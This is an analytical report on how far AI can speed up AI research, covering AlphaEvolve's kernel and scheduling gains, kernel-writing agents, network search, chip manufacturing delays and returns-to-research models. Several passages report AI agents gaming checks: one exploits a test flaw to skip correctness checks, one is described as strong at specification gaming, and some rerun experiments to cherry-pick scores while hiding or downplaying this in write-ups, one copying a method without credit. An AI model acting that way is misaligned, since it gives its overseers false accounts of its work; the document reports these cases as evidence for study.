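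The main limitation is that someone must be able to write the evaluation function. Kernels suit the method well because a computer can time them and check their outputs against the right answers.

### How a 23% gain became 1%

A chip multiplies large matrices in pieces called tiles, because only a small part of each matrix fits in the fast memory beside its arithmetic units. If both matrices have *N* rows and columns, and the tiles have *b* rows and columns, the chip has to fetch about

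2*N*³ / *b*

numbers from its main memory. With *N* = 4,096, doubling *b* from 64 to 128 cuts the total from 2.1 billion to 1.1 billion. But tiles that are too large don't fit in the fast memory, and the best size also depends on the shapes of the matrices and on what else the kernel does.

Engineers can have software try many tile sizes, but they must repeat this whenever the matrices change shape. They can also write a general rule by hand, which is slow and requires detailed knowledge of the chip. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule. DeepMind collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, timed each candidate rule on real TPUs with half of those shapes, and kept the other half for the final test. The rules changed only how the kernel divided the work, so they couldn't make its answers mathematically wrong.

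The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering according to Google DeepMind's white paper, or weeks according to its announcement.

The two percentages reveal how much of the training time the kernel took up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, less time. If the kernel took a fraction *f* of the training time, then

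*f* × 0.187 = 0.01

and *f* is about 5%. Google presumably rounded the 1%, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so this kernel must have handled only some of the multiplications. If AlphaEvolve did equally well on kernels that together took up half of the training time, it would save about 9%.

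A saving of 1% is small compared with the usual pace of progress. Algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so the time it takes to gain as much is

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 6 ≈ 2 days

At a more cautious threefold a year, progress takes a little over three days to match the 1% saving. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only as much as about ten days of progress at the sixfold rate. The 1% saving may still be well worth having, because it would come to $5 million on a $500 million training run, and later runs could use the same rule.

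### AlphaEvolve's other results at Google

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processor time to spare, and Google then can't use the rest of that machine. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

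−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, though Google's scheduler also considers other goals. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4. If the job needs 10% of the processor capacity and 50% of the memory, the score is −5.8.

Google DeepMind tested the rule in a simulator, then introduced it across the company's computing fleet. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google chose it over a neural network partly because the rule is a short formula, so engineers can read it and predict what it will do. It isn't clear how much this helps AI training, because the rule deals with processor capacity and memory rather than accelerators.

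AlphaEvolve's largest speedup in the announcement was up to 32.5%, for FlashAttention. This is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers don't normally edit. It also made the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. But Google DeepMind did this for a trained model that was answering queries on GPUs, so the result makes inference faster but doesn't directly shorten training.

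Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the TPUs themselves, and in 2025 it found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, write that AlphaEvolve accelerated the design of next-generation TPUs. But according to the white paper, synthesis software, which engineers run later in the design process anyway, independently found the same improvement, so the change may have made no difference to the finished chip.

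By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for optimising the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind. It also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in a cache, a small fast memory, whereas an earlier effort by engineers had taken months. Google didn't say how much faster or more efficient either change made its chips, and it hasn't updated its earlier figure of 1% for Gemini.

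Some of Google's customers report much larger gains from AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Substrate, a chip manufacturer, made its simulations of how light prints circuits several times faster. The customers' software probably had more room for improvement, because Google's specialists had already spent a long time on Gemini's code. These gains are therefore weak evidence of what AlphaEvolve could do for a leading AI developer.

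### Agents that write kernels

Many other groups have built agents that write kernels from scratch. They often test them on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. In each task, the agent has to write code that gives the same results as PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, but runs faster. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists results from several such agents and describes another. Its agent edits a kernel, runs five correctness checks on it, and keeps or discards the change before going on. At the end it tests the whole model again, since a faster kernel may make little difference to the model's total running time.

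The reported speedups depend heavily on what the new kernel has to beat:

| System | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSkill (2026) | 5.44 times, on single operations | PyTorch's standard kernels |
| CUDA-L1 (2026) | 3.12 times, on average | PyTorch's standard kernels |
| Astra (2025) | 1.32 times, on average | Kernels already in use for running language models |
| AlphaEvolve on FlashAttention (2025) | Up to 1.325 times | Code that a compiler had optimised |
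| AlphaEvolve on Gemini's kernel (2025) | 1.23 times, on average | A rule by Google's experts |

PyTorch's standard kernels are easy to beat because they have to work for every kind of network. PyTorch's optimiser, torch.compile, is harder to beat. CUDA Agent, a system from 2026, beat torch.compile on all of KernelBench's simpler tasks and on 92% of its whole-network tasks. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports an average speedup of 5.54 times on another benchmark, where its kernels were faster than the reference versions in 647 of 660 cases.

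A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference used a stronger baseline, FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models. The kernel in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's at the calculations in a mixture-of-experts network. The best score reported in the contest's track for agents with human help was 1.68. The team behind the faster kernel could not win a prize because of rules connected with US export controls.

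*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes another entry, which ran five operations 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as FlashInfer. The largest gains came from restructuring the work to suit NVIDIA's recent B200 chip and particular types of attention. A speedup of almost 30 times suggests that nobody had yet written a good kernel for that case. Agents working without human help produced slower kernels than agents to which people gave reference code, advice on measurements and rules about which changes to accept.

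Kernel improvements are limited because no kernel can exceed the chip's peak speed. *AutoKernel* reports that FlashAttention-2, an attention kernel written by people in 2023, reached 50–73% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's A100 chip. A rewrite that performs the same arithmetic on the same chip could therefore make it at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Some of the most impressive reported speedups have been false. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said it wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Users soon found that one kernel, reported to be 150 times as fast as the original, was actually three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had found a flaw in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

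Stronger models still have this problem. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which three models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to speed up the training of a small network on a single GPU. The network had to recognise 94% of the images in a standard collection. According to the post, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the three at both the task and specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal without achieving its purpose. Developers who rely on agents to find faster code therefore need tests that the agents can't manipulate, and writing them takes some of the time that the agents save.

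### Searching for better network structures

A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, while a better network structure can reduce how much calculation a model needs. Researchers have tried to automate the search for better structures since at least 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to design networks that recognise images. One neural network generated a description of another, layer by layer. The researchers then trained the described network and used its accuracy as the first network's reward. After 12,800 attempts on 800 GPUs, the method matched the best human designs.

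In 2017 Zoph, Le and two colleagues reduced the computation the search needed by looking for a small building block that they could repeat many times. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. A large network made from the best block was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human-designed network on ImageNet, a standard image test, and needed 28% less computation.

As with AlphaChip, proper comparisons with simple alternatives later cast doubt on how much the search methods had contributed. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked networks at random from the same set of possible designs and trained them. Random search did at least as well as a leading search method on both of their tests, one with images and one with text. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found in the same year that leading methods were no better on average than random choice. One reason was that researchers had narrowed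 the options so much beforehand that nearly every network in the set was good. Differences in how they trained the final networks often mattered more than the choice of network.

Automated search has occasionally produced something useful for language models. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary algorithm to modify the program that defines a transformer, the usual structure of language models. The result, Primer, matched an ordinary transformer with 1.9 billion parameters using about a third of the training compute. If that saving holds for much larger models, it equals about seven months of algorithmic progress at a rate of sixfold a year. Some developers have since adopted one of Primer's changes, a very simple one that squares the output of a common operation.

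Language models can now propose the changes. In Google DeepMind's illustration of AlphaEvolve, the language model suggests increasing the number of blocks in a small image network from three to six and replacing the training procedure with a variant that usually works better. EvoPrompting, a Google system from 2023, used a language model to write and recombine code for networks that learn algorithms. Its designs beat the best earlier ones on 21 of 30 tasks. In 2025, researchers in China reported that their system ASI-Arch had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 improved designs for linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. All of these tests used networks far smaller than leading models, and a design that performs better in a small network may lose its advantage in a larger one.

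Testing a network structure also takes much longer than testing a kernel. A kernel runs in a fraction of a second, but a researcher has to train a network to judge it, and a realistic test needs a large training run. People or models that are good at predicting which ideas are worth trying therefore have an advantage.

Better model designs may also offer smaller gains than better training data, which saved more compute in Patel and Han's experiments. They found a 3.7-fold saving from model designs, or about 1.24-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of work on model designs, the yearly gain would rise to about 1.55-fold.

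### Whether agents can invent a training method

AI could also speed up training by finding better training methods. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, while people's best was 2,600, or 21% fewer. Prime Intellect gave them no internet access because agents in earlier experiments had seemed to focus too much on other people's entries. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. But no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

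*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder test by Epoch AI, which examined whether models could come up with something as good as a recent human invention they had never seen. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

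On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training considerably slower. In a fair comparison, which gave both methods about the same amount of time, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by reusing methods it already had. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores typically vary by one point between identical runs, the best of 20 will average nearly two points above the true level, so a useless method can appear to work. The models' records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them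 out.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still did not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, but note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test covers only one invention, so another might have been easier or harder to match.

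A July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a clearer division between engineering and research skills. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

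### One-off savings and compounding gains

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is a one-off. Later Gemini models can use the same kernel, but it won't make each of them another 1% more efficient to train than the last. For the gains to add up, AI has to keep finding new ones. An agent that saved 1% every month would make training about 13% more efficient over a year, while algorithmic progress at the current rate would multiply efficiency by six in the same time.

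Self-sustaining acceleration also requires each saving to make the next one easier to find, and cheaper training has only a very weak effect of this kind. In the model Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. If Google put all its savings into research and so had 1% more research compute, progress would speed up by less than 0.5%. In 2025, Google DeepMind called the gains "moderate" and wrote that each turn of this loop takes months.

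Kernel improvements are the least likely of these to compound, because the chip's peak speed limits them. If a training run used 40% of that speed, perfect kernels would make it 2.5 times as fast, which is worth about six months of algorithmic progress. New chips and network designs need new kernels, so agents will continue to have work, but much of it will be recovering the efficiency that developers had before the change. Better training methods and network structures have no such obvious limit, but agents have so far been much worse at inventing them than at tuning code.

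AI could still produce compounding gains by doing more of the research. The tile-size rule took days to find instead of weeks or months, a much larger saving than the 1% cut in training time. If agents do the same for many kinds of engineering, researchers can try more ideas, including ones the agents would not have had. This would explain how AI can speed up a whole company's research, as METR found at Anthropic, but fail Epoch AI's test, where it had to work alone.

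Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for such acceleration at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders can't check the evidence in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

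## How manufacturing delays limit the speed of the loop

Google could run AlphaEvolve's faster kernel on TPUs it already owned, but a better chip has to be manufactured and installed before anyone can use it. The wait depends on how much has to change. A new design for an existing factory takes about a year to reach data centres, a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output, and a new manufacturing process takes five to seven years.

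### From tape-out to a working data centre

OpenAI waited about six months after tape-out for the first Jalapeño chips, and expected to wait about seven more months for a limited number of working systems.

Mass production adds more delays. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an accelerator's main silicon chips about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and package them about eight weeks before shipment. These delays apply to every batch, even when the design is old.

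Production of a new chip also starts in small volumes. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected NVIDIA to ship more older Blackwell chips than new Rubin chips that year, because Blackwell's supply chain was more mature.

Data centres often take longer to build than chips take to make. The very large AI sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation (GlobeSt, *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers*, 2026). xAI completed its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical. Getting electricity can take even longer. In most US markets, the shell of a data centre takes 18–24 months to build, while the average wait for power is four years (Lovely, *How Long Does It Take to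 Power a Data Center?*, 2026).

Companies can build a data centre while engineers are still designing the chips for it, so the years of construction don't all add to the chip's schedule. But if AI suddenly made chip design much faster, developers would have to run the new chips in buildings and on power connections they had planned years earlier.

### New factories and new processes

A chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC is adding three factories for its 3-nanometre process, which most new accelerators use. In April it expected volume production to start in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. By October it had brought the Arizona start date forward to the third quarter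 of 2027 and announced another Taiwanese factory for 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results.

A new process takes longer than a new factory. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a process, building the factories and raising production takes five to seven years. The company plans to start volume production with its next major process, A14, in 2028. A process that TSMC began developing with AI's help in 2026 would reach high volume between 2031 and 2033, unless AI also shortened the work.

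Output grows gradually even after a new process enters volume production. TSMC's 2-nanometre process reached that stage at the end of 2025 but accounted for only 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, despite a plan to start production at five facilities within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls that plan unprecedented.

But new processes account for only part of the improvement in accelerators. TSMC's A14 process will use 25–30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed, so a chip could do about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work with the same power. TSMC's major processes now arrive about three years apart, and at the 1.41-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's data, accelerators become 2.8 times as fast in three years. The rest of the gain has to come from larger chips, higher power use and better design, and AI could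 help with design without waiting for a new process.

### What was scarce in 2026

The main shortage has changed several times. In 2025 it was probably packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory beside an accelerator's main chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic chips, which do the calculations.

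By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought that packaging was becoming easier to get and that 3-nanometre wafers had become the biggest constraint. TSMC had to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines, before it could add more machines. In July, however, Wei described packaging as so tight that it limited customers' growth. Packaging and both 3- and 2-nanometre wafers were still scarce in September, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). CoWoS is TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators. By December Broadcom was also short of optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

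AI companies have grown quickly partly by taking over production capacity from smartphones. This can't continue for long. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, after which growth will depend mostly on new factories.

Memory supply is also hard to expand. High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and NVIDIA's Rubin has 50% more of it than the original Blackwell. A faster accelerator that needs more memory may therefore be harder to produce in large numbers.

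Finished chips also need electricity. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes data centre projects delayed by permits and by shortages of equipment and labour. Morgan Stanley forecasts that by 2028, US data centre developers could lack about a third of the power needed to run the chips it expects companies to sell, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜), a Chinese summary of Bryant's column. AI companies already hold almost $350 billion of assets that are not yet in use.

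A power shortage would make additional chips less useful and increase the value of more efficient ones. The research group BloombergNEF suggests replacing older chips in existing data centres with NVIDIA's latest ones. If the new chips did twice as much computing per unit of electricity, a site at full capacity could double its output without a new power connection. More efficient AI-designed hardware could therefore add computing capacity even when developers can't build new sites fast enough.

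### What instant design would gain

Suppose that one turn of the loop takes 24 months, of which design takes nine and manufacturing and installation take 15. Instant design would shorten the turn to 15 months and allow

24 / 15 = 1.6

times as many turns. In ten years, there would be eight turns instead of five. If each turn doubled the speed of chips, they would become 256 times as fast instead of 32 times. The yearly growth factor would rise from 1.41, the rate in Epoch AI's data, to 1.74.

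Once AI has made design fast, speeding up the physical steps would save more time than speeding up design further. If design were instant and the physical steps took half as long, each turn of the loop would take 7.5 months, allowing 3.2 times as many turns in the same period as before either change.

The example favors AI because it assumes that each chip is still twice as fast as the last. New manufacturing processes would not arrive any sooner, so designers would have to find more of the improvement themselves, which they might be able to do. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) draws on interviews about chip design. The interviewees thought that an AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise computing per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year, and that a perfect GPU design might raise it by a factor of 10 to 100 or more.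 These are guesses, and designers could make the jump to a perfect design only once.

### Why a new chip raises total computing power slowly

When a new chip goes on sale, developers still own all their old ones. If a share *s* of the installed chips have the new design, and each is *k* times as fast as an old chip, total computing power is

1 + *s* × (*k* − 1)

times what it would be if all the chips were old. The number of chips in leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year, according to Epoch AI research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. The table applies that rate to a stock of 100 chips. It assumes that the new design is twice as fast, and that it makes up 40% of the chips added in the first year and all of those added later.

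| Years after launch | Installed chips | Share with the new design | Total computing power, relative to old chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 15% | 1.15 times |
| 2 | 256 | 47% | 1.47 times |
| 3 | 410 | 67% | 1.67 times |

AI's contribution is smaller than these figures, because engineers would have improved the chip anyway. If AI made the new chip 10% faster than it would otherwise have been, total computing power would be 2.6% higher after one year, 6.4% after two and 8% after three, by which time the next chip would probably be on sale.

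A developer can avoid some of this delay by using its new chips together in one data centre for its largest training run. The next model would then benefit fully from the new design. A developer can spread research experiments and large numbers of AI agents across old and new hardware, so the average speed of all its chips matters more for that work.

### A model of delayed feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay with the other conditions for a self-sustaining loop. The central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

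*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one if *R* is above 1, but its effect fades if *R* is below 1. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change *R*. For chips, shortages would reduce *χ*, because a better design can't improve the next AI while its owner is waiting for wafers or electricity.

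Delay determines how fast the feedback grows. Suppose that an improvement puts AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by an amount *ξ*. Burtsev's equation for this lead is

d*ξ*/d*t* = *v* × [−*σξ*(*t*) + *χaξ*(*t* − *τ*)]

where *v* is the current pace of progress. The first term shrinks the lead because progress gets harder as AI advances. The second term increases it, but depends on how large the lead was *τ* years ago, since improvements take that long to make research more productive. When progress is very fast, the two terms nearly cancel, and the lead grows by a factor of *R* every *τ* years. Extra money or researchers can't push it beyond that rate.

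For *R* = 1.5, the equation gives these times for the lead to double:

| Delay | When progress is slow | When progress is very fast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 years | 3.4 years |
| 15 months | 19 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 months | 18 years | 10 months |

The slow column uses the starting pace in Burtsev's reference case, where AI without feedback takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at economically or scientifically important tasks. At that pace, delay hardly matters, and a loop with *R* above 1 could look like ordinary progress for years. Delay matters a great deal when progress is fast, so long manufacturing times would hold the hardware loop back most in the rapid takeoffs that some forecasters expect.

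Nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* for AI research, so Burtsev tries several values. The delay is half a year in all the main scenarios, which fits software better than chips. With weak feedback, *R* stays below 1, but AGI arrives after 21 years instead of 24. With very strong feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years, and AI reaches a higher threshold for superintelligence less than six months later. In every scenario that starts to accelerate, *R* eventually falls below 1 again because further progress becomes too hard.

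Burtsev treats limits on the supply of computing power separately because they can delay the use of more capable AI without changing *R*. In one illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. But according to research ITPro describes, the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the speed of those chips have each grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that combined rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. If recent growth continued, hardware would therefore be a much looser limit than in Burtsev's illustration.

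### How far AI has shortened the delays

Companies have sped up some of the physical steps, but mainly through money and urgency, so this is only weak evidence that AI could do the same. xAI built Colossus several times faster than is typical. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market rumours that it could reach 200,000 in 2027, although the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

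AI and faster computing have greatly sped up some of the calculations used in manufacturing, such as those for masks, but have sped up manufacturing itself much less. Better simulation might eventually replace some of the experiments needed to develop a new process, but so far it hasn't visibly shortened TSMC's schedule. Wei says that the technology keeps getting more complex and that there are "no shortcuts".

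Better yields, meaning fewer defective products, would raise output without a new factory. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging yields are already above 98%, so eliminating every remaining defect would raise output by only about 2%. New processes have more room for improvement. In July, TSMC reported a yield of almost 90% for test memories made with its A14 process, so perfect yields would have produced at least 11% more of them. AI that found the causes of defects sooner could help TSMC reach high output earlier, though only once for each process.

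Updates to kernels and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, don't require any manufacturing. Of the responses to manufacturing delays, this is the most advanced, since Google already uses AI-found code to train Gemini. A kernel that made every installed chip 10% faster would provide the whole gain at once, whereas a chip that was 10% better would take more than three years to add as much in the example above. Software improvements can therefore keep the loop going between chip generations.

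Robots that build chip factories are the least advanced, and in 2026 the industry was still short of people. Top electrical engineers were earning up to $750,000, according to 卜. 张 reports that even Musk, who plans a chip factory called Terafab, has been discussing a partnership with TSMC. TSMC insists on operating any factory the two share.

So far, AI has contributed to chip production by increasing investment in it. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, mostly because of demand for AI, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. But investment was slow to respond. The AI building boom began in late 2022, and Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Caution may partly explain the delay. Wei says that customers honestly report how many chips they want, but that their forecasts don't add up to a true total.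 TSMC's extra 3-nanometre factories will open in 2027 and 2028, about five years after the boom began. The next round of investment could move faster because TSMC is now convinced that demand will last, but each new factory will still take two to three years to build.

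## Whether hardware research pays back enough to sustain acceleration

Manufacturing delays limit how fast a hardware feedback loop can run, but the loop will keep speeding up as long as better hardware adds to AI's research ability faster than further improvements get harder to find. For chips, the historical record suggests that better hardware would do this by a wide margin. But chip companies paid for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, and AI can directly supply only the thinking that researchers do.

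### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let *S* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists often assume that

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^λ / *A*^β

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes the technology grow twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress only 71% as fast once *A* has doubled.

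With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that chips twice as fast can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so acceleration requires *r* to be above 1.

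Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that takes 12. If *r* is 0.5, those two doublings take four and eight years. In Solomonoff's 1985 example, each doubling takes half as long as the last because ideas never get harder to find.

It is possible to estimate *r* from history without knowing λ or β. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly make up for the increasing difficulty, so

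*r* = doublings of the technology / doublings of research effort

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the human population as an example of a loop with *r* above 1. A larger population had more farmers and more people who might find better ways to farm, so doubling the population more than doubled the food supply. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed, so a loop can stop accelerating even after centuries of acceleration.

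In the equation, a faster chip only makes it possible to run more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the extra computing power to make AI more intelligent.

### Two readings of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold (4.2 doublings). The number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, or about 5 times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5.

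Sceptics point out that the industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same growth rate, which means research productivity halved about every ten years. But Forethought points out that each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the technology.

The sceptics' figure and Forethought's are both right. The first shows that ideas got harder to find, so β is above zero, but Forethought's shows that this didn't happen fast enough to prevent acceleration, so β is below λ. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

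Research productivity can fall so quickly even in a field with such good returns. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research and therefore reached the harder problems sooner. Returns were much lower in most other fields. For the US economy as a whole, β was 3.4, which gives an *r* of about 0.3. For corn yields, *r* was between 0.1 and 0.2. If AI took over all the research in a field with returns this low, progress would speed up at first and then slow down.

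The estimate for chips depends on which spending counts as research on Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures, and each implies a value for *r*:

| Measure of research effort | Increase, 1971–2014 | Doublings of effort | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18 times | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest is about semiconductors | 8 times | 3.0 | 7.2 |
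| All research at chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26 times | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347 times | 8.4 | 2.5 |

The blog Nintil objects that the data combine very different companies. Intel spends far more than any of the others, and Nintil doubts that some of them, such as Broadcom, ever made a chip that belongs on the Moore's law chart. But *r* stays well above 1 on every measure. The lowest value is probably an underestimate. Intel was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so much of the 347-fold increase came from its growing share of the industry.

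The choice of λ doesn't affect *r* either. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ at 0.75, to allow for duplicated work, the estimate of β fell in the same proportion. The lower λ would make any acceleration more gradual, though.

It is less certain that the estimate applies to today's accelerators, because the data end in 2014 and doubling the number of transistors doesn't always double the useful work a chip does. But if research effort kept growing at its historical rate, *r* would be as low as 1 only if chip performance doubled as slowly as about once every ten years. Accelerators in the largest training runs have been doubling in speed about every two years, though partly by using more silicon and power.

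Manufacturing improvements alone are slower. At the pace TSMC plans for its next major process, energy efficiency would double every six to eight years. If research effort still doubles about every ten years, *r* for this part of chip technology is only about 1.5.

### If AI supplies only the thinking

Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective number of researchers" by dividing companies' research spending by the average income of men with a university degree, rather than by counting people. That spending also covered equipment and materials, so an *r* of 5 describes what happens when companies double everything they use for research, whereas AI would directly double only the thinking.

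Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which reduces *r* from 5 to 3. It then doubles *r* to about 6, because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. Finally, it lowers *r* to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and allows for a further reduction as chips approach physical limits.

These adjustments are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the 60% figure. If *r* is 5 for all inputs together, *r* for thinking alone stays above 1 as long as thinking accounts for more than a fifth of the inputs. The margin is much smaller for new manufacturing processes. If *r* is 1.5 for all inputs and thinking accounts for 60% of them, *r* for thinking alone is 0.9, just below the threshold, unless the benefit of more capable AI raises it above 1.

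A more important assumption is that extra thinking can make up for a lack of equipment. Forethought's calculation is equivalent to

effort = thinking^0.6 × equipment^0.4

With this formula, enough thinking can raise research effort to any level, even if nobody buys another machine. But the two may be complements, which means that each is of little use without the other. A simple formula for that case is

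effort = 1 / (0.6/thinking + 0.4/equipment)

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and only thinking increases:

| Increase in thinking | Research effort if thinking can replace equipment | Research effort if they are complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |
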